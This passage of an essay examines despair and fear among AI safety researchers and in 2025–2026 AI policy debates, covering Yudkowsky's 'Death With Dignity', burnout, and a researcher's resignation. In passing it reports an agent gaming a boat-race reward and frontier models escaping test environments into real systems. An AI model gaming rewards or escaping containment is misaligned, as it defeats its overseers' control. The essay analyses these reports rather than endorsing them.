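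The second round of forecasts matters because effects in a survey may not last or may not carry over to ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single open conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations immediately afterwards, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion had little effect. The treatments differed in more than timing, so this doesn't prove that the first effect would have faded, but it is a good reason to check. The researchers should pay people well to come back, since only about a quarter did so in the large American climate trial.

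Even a successful trial would not show whether its findings about forecasting accidents also hold for forecasting extinction. Judging by the Harvard experts, its results might also not apply to people who know the subject well. The researchers should therefore recruit some of the people who build AI systems or write the rules for them, even if only a few hundred agree to take part.

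## Despair among AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers may think about the danger of AI every day for years, whereas most participants in the message trials read one article about it. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told these researchers that they would almost certainly fail. In his post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to have. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

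The date of Yudkowsky's post made it look like a joke, and Kraus (2025) notes that it was ostensibly one in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. But Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote the best-known reply, had heard Yudkowsky make nearly all the same points on other occasions. Yudkowsky had given up on humanity's survival, which counts as despair in the sense used here, yet he told people to keep working. He said he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard himself.

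### The argument for dignity

Yudkowsky thought that people who can't bear bad odds tend to make one of two mistakes. The first is to plan around a comforting assumption. Suppose a researcher has a scheme that works only if some convenient thing is true. She reasons that if it's false everyone will die anyway, so she may as well assume it's true. Yudkowsky objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If each has a 30% chance of being true, independently of the others, then after four of them she is planning for a world with less than a 1% chance of being the real one, and she won't be in a position to use any help that turns up in the real world.

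This is nearly the opposite of Pettit's advice to act as if the odds were better than they are.

The second mistake is to turn to reckless schemes, such as lying to the public or breaking the law. Yudkowsky thought these almost never work and usually do damage, because the people who invent them dismiss every objection by saying everyone is doomed otherwise. He also argued against lying to keep people's spirits up, because if an unexpected chance of survival appeared, people would have to coordinate quickly, and nobody would believe those who had lied.

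His remedy was to ask which action is more dignified. A dignified person remembers the real odds, tells the truth and keeps trying. She can do this whatever the odds are, so she still has a goal when the forecast gets worse. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* argues that such a goal is worth having because people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of whatever has the best chance.

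### Measuring dignity in bits

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds of survival are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% to 0.0002% | 1 to 999,999 | 2 to 999,998 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 98 | 1.01 |
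| 50% to 51% | 50 to 50 | 51 to 49 | 0.06 |
| 98% to 99% | 98 to 2 | 99 to 1 | 1.01 |

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about 18 times as many bits of log-odds as raising it from 50% to 51%, though both add one percentage point. Measuring progress in bits is meant to help motivate researchers. A researcher who doubles a tiny chance of survival sees no change if she rounds to the nearest percent, but in bits she sees a gain of about one.

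Small contributions can add up. If seven independent projects each double the odds of survival, adding one bit each, the chance of survival rises from 1% to 56%. Yudkowsky accepted that enough dignity might mean not dying at all, but he told people not to get their hopes up. His caution makes sense if the starting chance is much lower, because seven doublings from one in a million reach only about 0.01%.

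But bits are a poor guide to how much is at stake. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million earns as much dignity as raising it from 1% to 2%, but saves only a ten-thousandth as many lives on average. This matters for deciding how hard to work. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance was around 50%, because effort made the most difference then. One extra bit raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to 2%. Bits still work for choosing between two projects with certain effects and the same starting probability, because the one that adds more bits also adds more probability.

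Bits can also mislead someone who averages them over uncertain results. Suppose the chance of survival is 5%, and a project is equally likely to raise it to 20% or cut it to 0.1%. The project doubles the chance of survival to about 10% on average, but the log-odds fall from −4.2 bits to an average of −6.0, so someone counting bits would turn it down. At high odds, counting bits can favour a harmful project. If the chance is 95%, it favours a project that is equally likely to raise it to 99.9% or cut it to 80%, although the average chance falls to about 90%. A researcher should therefore use plain probabilities to choose a plan, even if counting bits may help her keep going with it.

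### Playing to win

Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's odds and strategy for the sake of argument but objected to the slogan "dying with dignity", because it makes most people think of terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He preferred advice from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind and knows she will probably lose should still try to win, rather than try to lose by less. She should work out which cards could still win her the game, her "outs", and play so that she wins if one of them turns up.

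Some readers replied that a card player knows what is in her deck, while nobody has a list of the ways to survive advanced AI. Someone who plays for the few outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. For example, if she believes the only hope is to delay AI by any means, she might do something that discredits everyone else who wants to slow it down. Another reader added that one out might be that the danger is smaller than it looks, in which case ordinary sensible behaviour is best.

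Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find and said people might have to spend most of their time looking for them. He worried more about too few people trying to think of good plans than about a few people thinking of dangerous ones. The reply was that it's much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan could do harm overall even if it misled very few people.

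Others thought that Yudkowsky's framing spread hopelessness. One reader felt that aiming for dignity amounted to giving up, and expected to fight less hard for it than for a future worth having. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation after repeatedly hearing Yudkowsky say that everyone's plans would fail. But another reader said that the post, together with a report on failed alignment strategies, had finally persuaded them to work on the problem, because they could no longer expect the experts to handle it. These are anecdotes about a few people. A trial could give newcomers one slogan or the other and count how many were still working on AI safety a year later.

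In *Against Desperation*, Seru (2026) objects to the idea that the situation is hopeless if AI systems that outperform top human experts arrive before anyone can align them. Seru thinks that people and such systems might still live well together, and that trying to force AI into obedience makes this less likely. Yudkowsky would answer that an unaligned superintelligence would have no reason to keep people alive. Seru's hope depends on this disputed point, but the post rightly says that despair does harm by leading people to stop preparing for outcomes they have ruled out.

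### Disputed odds

Many people who take the danger seriously think survival is much more likely than Yudkowsky did. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving 2026). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al. 2025) quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Even MIRI's researchers disagreed, with five of them giving estimates of the risk from 66% to 98% in a survey about a year before Yudkowsky's post.

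Nobody can check these numbers, but they affect how much is lost when a researcher despairs and quits. Suppose her career would add 0.06 bits to the log-odds of survival. That would raise a 50% chance of survival by about one percentage point, but a 1% chance by only about 0.04 points. If the chance is really 50% and she quits because she believes it is 1%, she gives up about 25 times as much as she thinks.

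She can take this into account without being an optimist. If she gives the lower figure a 90% chance of being right and the higher one 10%, her career is worth about 0.14 points on average, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the possibility that she is too pessimistic. She gives the better case only as much weight as she thinks it deserves, so she isn't making the comforting assumption that Yudkowsky warned about.

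### What Yudkowsky and MIRI argued later

Yudkowsky was still bleak in his 2023 TED talk. "I do not have any realistic plan," he told the audience, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. By 2025 Bensinger and colleagues, writing for MIRI, expected human extinction if researchers built superintelligence with anything like current methods, but said governments could avert it with a sufficiently aggressive response.

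In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky called for an international treaty under which governments would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow people to use them only under supervision. For comparison, he noted that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons, and that so far they have been wrong. He was amazed that American politicians seemed to have listened to him. He had told supporters of a national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country, and they later added limits on chip exports to their proposal.

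The tone had changed a good deal by September 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asked for "all hands on deck". Soares (2026) also called for immediate action that month in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*.

They were now putting their effort into stopping anyone from building a superintelligence, so the change of tone does not mean that they had become more confident about solving alignment. In 2022 Yudkowsky had argued that if two leading companies gave up, a third would destroy the world about a year later. A treaty that binds everyone is meant to prevent that. The change of tone may also be weak evidence of the odds they would give in private, because campaigners who ask the public for help can hardly say that help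 is useless.

### Why despair can favour gambles

A researcher who thinks the careful plan has a 5% chance of success will prefer a gamble with a 20% chance. If she is right about both, the gamble raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. If the careful plan had a 30% chance, her despair has led her to lower the chance of success by 10 points.

Despair pushes a researcher toward a gamble only if it lowers her estimate of the careful plan by a larger factor than her estimate of the gamble. If she divided both chances by six, she would put the careful plan at 5% and the gamble at about 3%, and she would still choose the careful plan. But people usually know the faults of a plan they have worked on for years, while a new scheme has faults that nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky wrote that in a field as difficult as alignment, a scheme that looks 40% likely to work has no real chance.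 Someone who discounted every gamble this harshly would find few of them tempting.

Poor odds also make terrible side effects look acceptable. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that did some crucial piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He was explaining how hard alignment is, and he thought that AI would almost certainly kill everyone by default, which would make this bargain excellent. For someone who thinks that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving without such an AI, accepting a 49% chance of extinction would lower that chance to 51%.

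Economists call a similar pattern "gambling for resurrection". In the 1980s many American savings banks were insolvent but still open. Cautious lending couldn't rescue them, so their owners had a reason to make very risky loans. A bank survived if its loans paid off, and government insurance covered most of the losses to depositors if they didn't. Political scientists have used the same idea to explain why leaders who expect to lose power after a defeat may prolong a war that is going badly.

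Behavioural scientists write about a "desperation threshold", the level of resources below which a person can't meet basic needs. Someone just above it should avoid risks that could push her under, but someone below it may do better by gambling, because the safe option guarantees failure. In feeding experiments, small birds called juncos preferred a variable supply of food when the steady supply was too small to live on, though later experiments on other animals have had mixed results.

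A researcher who despairs about AI has only a disputed forecast to go on, whereas a hungry bird or an insolvent banker has fairly good evidence of how badly things are going. She may also be gambling with other people's lives, as the banker gambles with other people's money, since everyone who would have survived under a careful plan shares the risk of a reckless one.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written shortly afterwards, argued that desperation doesn't make violence work, because other people would carry on the research if Altman or any other executive disappeared, and campaigners would lose public sympathy. Yudkowsky compared such violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which is useless however sure the parent is that the child will die. In terms of the example above,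 violence is a gamble with no chance of success, so it is never better than the careful plan, and it also makes that plan less likely to succeed.

One reader thought the comparison missed how an attacker might reason. Puppies don't contribute to cancer, but Altman does contribute to the race to build AI, so an attacker could believe that removing him would gain time. Yudkowsky's point about replacement answers this better than the comparison does. Yudkowsky also cited statistics showing that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often. Another reader objected that movements that succeed through violence tend to hide it afterwards, which would bias the statistics in favor of nonviolence.

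### Working as if it were an emergency

Anna Salamon, who helped found an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, noticed that people were putting parts of their lives on hold because they thought of AI as an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) suggests asking how long the emergency will last and how well one knows what to do about it. Skipping sleep may help with a problem that will be over in five hours, but not with one that lasts a year. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows why she is working extra hours. Someone with no clear idea of how to help is probably better off keeping her health, friends and wider interests, since she can't tell which of her abilities she will need.

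Suppose a researcher normally does 1 unit of work a month. If she gives up sleep and weekends, she does 1.4 units a month for three months, then burns out and does 0.5 a month for the next six. After three months she is 1.2 units ahead. She loses that lead in about two and a half more months, and by the end of the ninth month she has done 7.2 units instead of 9. Overworking gets more done only if the work that matters ends within about five and a half months.

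Salamon thought the most dangerous period might be a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that nobody had a clear idea of what to do. So she advised most people to build abilities useful in many situations. She made an exception for changes that an emergency prompts but that also strengthen people in the long run, such as finding the courage to attempt research that might produce something new.

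One reader admitted being drawn to emergencies because an emergency, such as a fire that just has to be put out, removes hard choices. The reader added that anyone who convinces others that a cause is an emergency gains a great deal of their attention, so people should expect to hear of more emergencies than there are.

Studies of time pressure support some of this caution. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those running late. Being in a hurry seems to make people neglect whatever isn't part of the task. Teresa Amabile and her colleagues at Harvard later collected daily diaries from 177 employees in seven companies, and found less creative thinking on days of extreme time pressure, except among people who could concentrate on one important problem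 without interruption. The diaries show only a correlation, and neither study followed people who believed for years that time was running out.

Superintelligence may now be much closer than it looked in 2022. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks it could arrive by about early 2028 unless someone slows it down. He relies heavily on a November 2026 report by the evaluator METR on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. He says that most people doing non-technical work on AI safety are pursuing plans that will produce results too late, and that they should switch to plans that could achieve a pause or a managed slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He suggests pressing the AI companies directly, lobbying California's government, and lobbying the federal government if there is a much worse incident than those of the summer.

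A shorter deadline changes Salamon's first answer but not her second. Suppose a fast plan raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point whenever superintelligence arrives, while a slow plan raises it by 3 points but only if there are several years left. The fast plan is better when the chance of an early arrival is above two thirds. Below that, it would be a mistake for everyone to rush into fast plans, even though an early arrival could still be more likely than not. The field can also pursue both, and Jurkovic himself wants some people to keep working on alignment. People who believe little time is left, like those who fear a rival's bomb, need to decide in advance what evidence would show that they have more.

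### Distress and burnout

Most published accounts of distress in AI safety are anecdotal. Salamon had the impression that burnout was more common than was good for the work. Several people had told her that AI safety or effective altruism, a movement to find the best ways to do good, had left them unable to have serious hobbies. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares the situation to a terminal illness, made more painful by its author's earlier hope that people alive today might live for thousands of years. Others have written about months of low mood after AI advanced faster than they expected, and about parents who fear that their children won't live to adulthood.

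*Not the end of all value* describes several ways people cope. Some work even harder, though it wears them down. Others decide that alignment is easy after all, or that superhuman AI will never come, and some leave the field. Witte's theory of fear appeals similarly predicts that frightened people who doubt they can do anything about a danger will tend to deal with their fear instead of the danger. But good arguments may also convince someone that alignment is easy, so that belief alone doesn't show that she is in denial.

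Yudkowsky thinks people have more control over their despair than they realise. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), he wrote that he refuses to act out the cliché of someone driven mad by the coming apocalypse, reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him, and simply decides to stay sane. He thinks people who expect to break down are more likely to do so, and he distinguishes planning to stay sane from predicting that he will. He doubted that his methods would work for many others and accepted that some people need medication rather than clearer thinking.

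A reader replied that knowing what a sane response would be is harder than avoiding melodrama, especially for someone whose sense of purpose depends on the world outlasting her. Yudkowsky answered that staying still and dying quietly was already a better plan than going crazy, and that people could switch to a better one as soon as they thought of it. His answer sets a minimum standard, but it won't get a discouraged researcher back to work.

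These accounts can't show how common distress is. People who are struggling may be more likely to write about it, or too exhausted to write at all, and those who have left the field may never post again. Graduate students and start-up employees often burn out too, so long hours and insecure jobs may explain some of the distress people blame on thoughts of extinction. Researchers could separate these causes by surveying people when they enter AI safety and every six months afterward, including those who leave, and comparing them with people in similar jobs elsewhere in computer science. If they also recorded each person's estimate of the risk every time, they could see whether distress comes before or after gloomier forecasts.

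## The 2025–2026 dispute over fear in AI policy

Executives at AI companies have given much the same warnings as AI safety researchers, but they also sell the technology, so critics suspect their motives. That suspicion became a political argument in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about how frightened he was.

### Clark's fear and Sacks's accusation

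Clark (2025) published a talk called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431*. As a child he was afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom, but when he turned on the light he saw only a lampshade or a pile of clothes. He said that with AI, people have turned on the light and found "true creatures".

Clark gave several reasons for being "deeply afraid". In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's CEO, described an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game. It never finished the race, because it scored more points by driving its boat in circles and repeatedly setting it on fire. Clark thinks companies still can't reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. He also noted that Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as if it knew what it was, and that AI had begun to write some of the code for its successors.

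Anyone can examine these reasons, but the bedroom story assumes its conclusion. The light showed the child that his fear was unfounded, and it might have shown the same about fear of AI. Clark also said that people are guaranteed to lose if they believe the creature isn't real. That claim leaves out the harm a false alarm can do.

Clark called himself an optimist too. He mostly meant that he expected AI to become very powerful soon, but he was also optimistic that people could make it safe. His proposals were fairly mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data about job losses, users' mental health and misbehaving models. But he added that a public crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit people's fear.

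David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied to Clark that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests, for example by burdening its smaller rivals. Sacks was also warning of a danger himself, since he blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

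A week later, Amodei pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. This is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't using the law to crush startups. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic wasn't using the law against its larger rivals, because a company that already publishes its protocols loses little when its competitors have to do the same.

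### Amodei on fear and hope

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had already explained why he talked so much about danger. He argued that market forces would bring many of AI's benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. He also thought AI executives who praise their own technology sound like propagandists. But he devoted the essay to what AI might achieve, such as curing diseases, because he thought fear alone wouldn't motivate people and they needed something to fight for.

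The message trials only partly support this. In Roniger's experiment, the hope that worked was hope of reducing the danger. Amodei's essay instead offers a wonderful future if all goes well, much like the script that failed in Engagious's focus groups.

In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wanted to "jolt people awake" while avoiding "doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. He thought that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and had provoked a backlash by calling for extreme measures without enough evidence. By 2026, he wrote, the danger was much closer, but politicians were mostly thinking about AI's opportunities.

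That may be right, but he didn't test it, and he also gave another explanation. He wrote that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, which makes it hard to pass even simple restrictions. Politicians might have lost interest in the risks for that reason, even if people had described them calmly.

Amodei also called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. That is true if the people who hold it stop trying, but Yudkowsky was nearly certain of failure and still told people to keep working. Amodei thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively. He wanted limited rules at first, and stricter ones if researchers found stronger evidence of danger. He said the search for evidence had to be honest enough to reveal a lack of danger as well, which makes his fear easier to correct than a belief that no result could change. But he ended the essay with "We have no time to lose", so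 he relied on urgency as well as hope.

### A resignation at Anthropic

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI development.

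On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake. He said his colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

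Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed the next day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Coxon's post made a claim about what AI developers believe. Hubinger was well placed to confirm that they believe it, but much less able to confirm that they are right, since nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker give one-in-ten odds of disaster. But uncertainty doesn't make the risk acceptable, because a researcher who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should still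 act as if it were 10%.

Shortly after Jacob left, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). That weekend Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

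Officials disagreed about the warning. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and left-wing Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and trusted the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government to reduce the harms. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. Sacks wrote that Anthropic should have to postpone its planned public share offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

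Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about the danger. Research on fear appeals suggests that this matters, because frightened people who see no useful action may just try to feel less afraid. Coxon told Fox News that countries had to cooperate because an arms race would be disastrous, but he offered much less guidance to ordinary readers.

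### Does doom sell the product?

Many people took Hubinger's post for advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that talking about them also sells AI, whether or not anyone intends it to, because a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilisation sounds capable of handling everyday tasks like email.

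Coxon is a poor example of someone warning for profit. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owned part of OpenAI, but he had criticised it just as harshly. Hubinger had also told possible investors that his employer had no plan for controlling the product it hoped to build, which would be unlikely to persuade them to invest.

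Serazio's own research raises another doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and empowerment. If fear of extinction made people want to buy AI, advertisers would presumably have used it. He could answer that the warnings impress investors instead of customers. But Lennard (2026) reports in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares fell in the days after Coxon's post. This is weak evidence, since many other things affect share prices over a few days. Researchers could test Serazio's claim by showing investors the same description of a company, with or without an extinction warning, and asking what they would pay for its shares.

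*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a better argument about money. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning. A general slowdown might preserve its lead. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, even if Amodei is sincere.

### Does it distract from present harms?

Lennard argues that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum had begun to oppose data centres and AI in classrooms.

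The evidence on individuals is mostly against Lennard, since the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction make people care less about present harms. But her claim is mainly about politics, and those experiments didn't involve politicians. Before Coxon's post, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict data centres. If Lennard is right, such efforts should have weakened afterwards. One test would be to count state bills and hearings on data centres, jobs and schools in the months before and after September, and compare them with those on other issues that compete for politicians' time.

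Clark's 2025 essay also makes the division look less sharp than Lennard suggests. Clark feared systems that might one day redesign themselves, but he also asked companies to release data on employment and child safety. Some measures, such as requiring companies to report when their models misbehave, could help with both kinds of harm. Lennard's worry is more serious for measures that compete for money and attention.

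### Is the warning false?

In October the science writer Philip Ball rejected the warning itself in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the industry has imposed a story in which brilliant men create machines too powerful for anyone else to understand. He thinks people in the industry have told it so successfully that they now seem to believe it, and that journalists have too readily assumed that the people who build AI must know best.

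He is right that skill at training a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction. Flattery might explain why executives would believe a false story, but it doesn't show that this story is false. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, objected more directly, telling Business Insider that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, though he considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks.

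The summer's escapes are evidence against the view that companies could easily contain their models. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because breaking into a computer falls far short of killing eight billion people. The disagreement is mostly about the steps between the two.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found something similar when they used AI models to extract the arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they identified 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. The two sides mainly disagreed about what AI will be able to do and what would follow, and seldom about present facts or values.

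Yann LeCun, an optimistic guest on the podcast, expects new defences to appear as AI improves, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk email. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimistic guest, thinks that permanently controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, and that humanity would get no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree largely about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can gradually help answer the first question.

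The study covers one podcast and only the reasons people gave in public. It can't show whether Yampolskiy is afraid because of his forecast or makes that forecast because he is afraid.

### What a speaker's motive can show

Every side in this dispute has something to gain. Anthropic sells AI, Sacks is an investor, and the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court. A motive affects how much anyone can learn from a warning.

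Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. An executive who profits from alarm has a 90% chance of giving a warning whether or not the danger is real. That warning should leave the reader's estimate at 10%, because it was equally likely either way. Now suppose a researcher with little to gain has a 60% chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. The researcher's warning should raise the reader's estimate to 40%.

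A selfish motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence without making the danger any less likely. A reader who lowers her estimate of the danger from 10% to 2% because she distrusts Amodei has made a mistake, unless he would be more likely to warn her if AI were safe than if it were dangerous. She would do better to ignore who is giving the warning and examine the reasons for it.

A sincere warning can also be weak evidence if many people could have given one. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 0.5% chance of wrongly concluding that their work may kill everyone and resigning over it. The chance that at least one will do so is over 99%. Coxon's sacrifice shows that he meant what he wrote, but it would have been more surprising if nobody in the industry had ever resigned like this. The agreement of several senior colleagues is somewhat better evidence, though they work together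 and may have persuaded one another.

### What followed, and what the warning caused

Coxon's post had 169 million views by 13 September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with similar warnings that got far less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million.

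Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen because so many people had turned against data centres. He also mentions "availability cascades", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for people finding a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't help show whether this warning was true. Hubinger's support also made Coxon's post different from the earlier ones.

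Over the next three months there were many signs of alarm about AI, but it is hard to show that Coxon caused them:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Connection with Coxon's warning |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | Polls first found majorities against data centres | Came before it |
| July | AI company employees asked for ways to slow development | Came before it |
| September | Hubinger, Amodei and several politicians made statements | Responded directly to it |
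| September | 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Unclear |
| October | 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast | Unclear |
| November | Over half of surveyed AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping | Unclear |
| November | Nonprofits sued to stop development of the most advanced models | They cited company leaders' warnings |
| November | Many employees doubted that their companies' best models were safe to release | They had their own evidence from inside |

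The 73% comes from a Quinnipiac poll that Our World in Data described in November, and it includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The 64% comes from an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, in which only 8% said AI was developing too slowly and majorities of both parties said too fast. To find out how far Coxon changed people's minds, pollsters would have needed to ask the same question shortly before and after his post. In early summer, 27% of voters had already told another pollster that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but that result can't serve as the comparison because the question was different.

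Amodei had faced a similar accusation in August, that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom. Fortune (2026) reported that he denied this but accepted that people had trouble trusting the industry.

The survey of researchers described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) suggests that support for slowing down extends well beyond safety campaigners. One resignation is unlikely to explain this, because AI researchers had heard the same arguments for years. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

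On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits' case included the warnings that critics had called marketing.

Later that month, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If they do, the test results would explain the decision better than a post on X would, although public pressure may have made it easier for employees to speak up.

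### The fear of falling behind

Fear can also lead people to develop AI faster. President Trump's administration has argued that international rules on AI would hobble the United States against China, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that a different fear, of cyberattacks, led the administration to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, despite its public opposition to strict rules.

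Amodei argued in January that stopping the development of powerful AI was "fundamentally untenable". He said that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as quickly, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as wanting to slow down but feeling unable to do so alone.

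A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Suppose there are two companies. The risk of a catastrophe is 2% if both slow down, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. A catastrophe costs each company 100 units, and a company that races alone gains 5 units at the other's expense. These are the average results for the first company:

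| | Second company slows down | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows down | −2 | −11 |
| First company races | −1 | −10 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −10 instead of −2. A binding agreement would make both better off.

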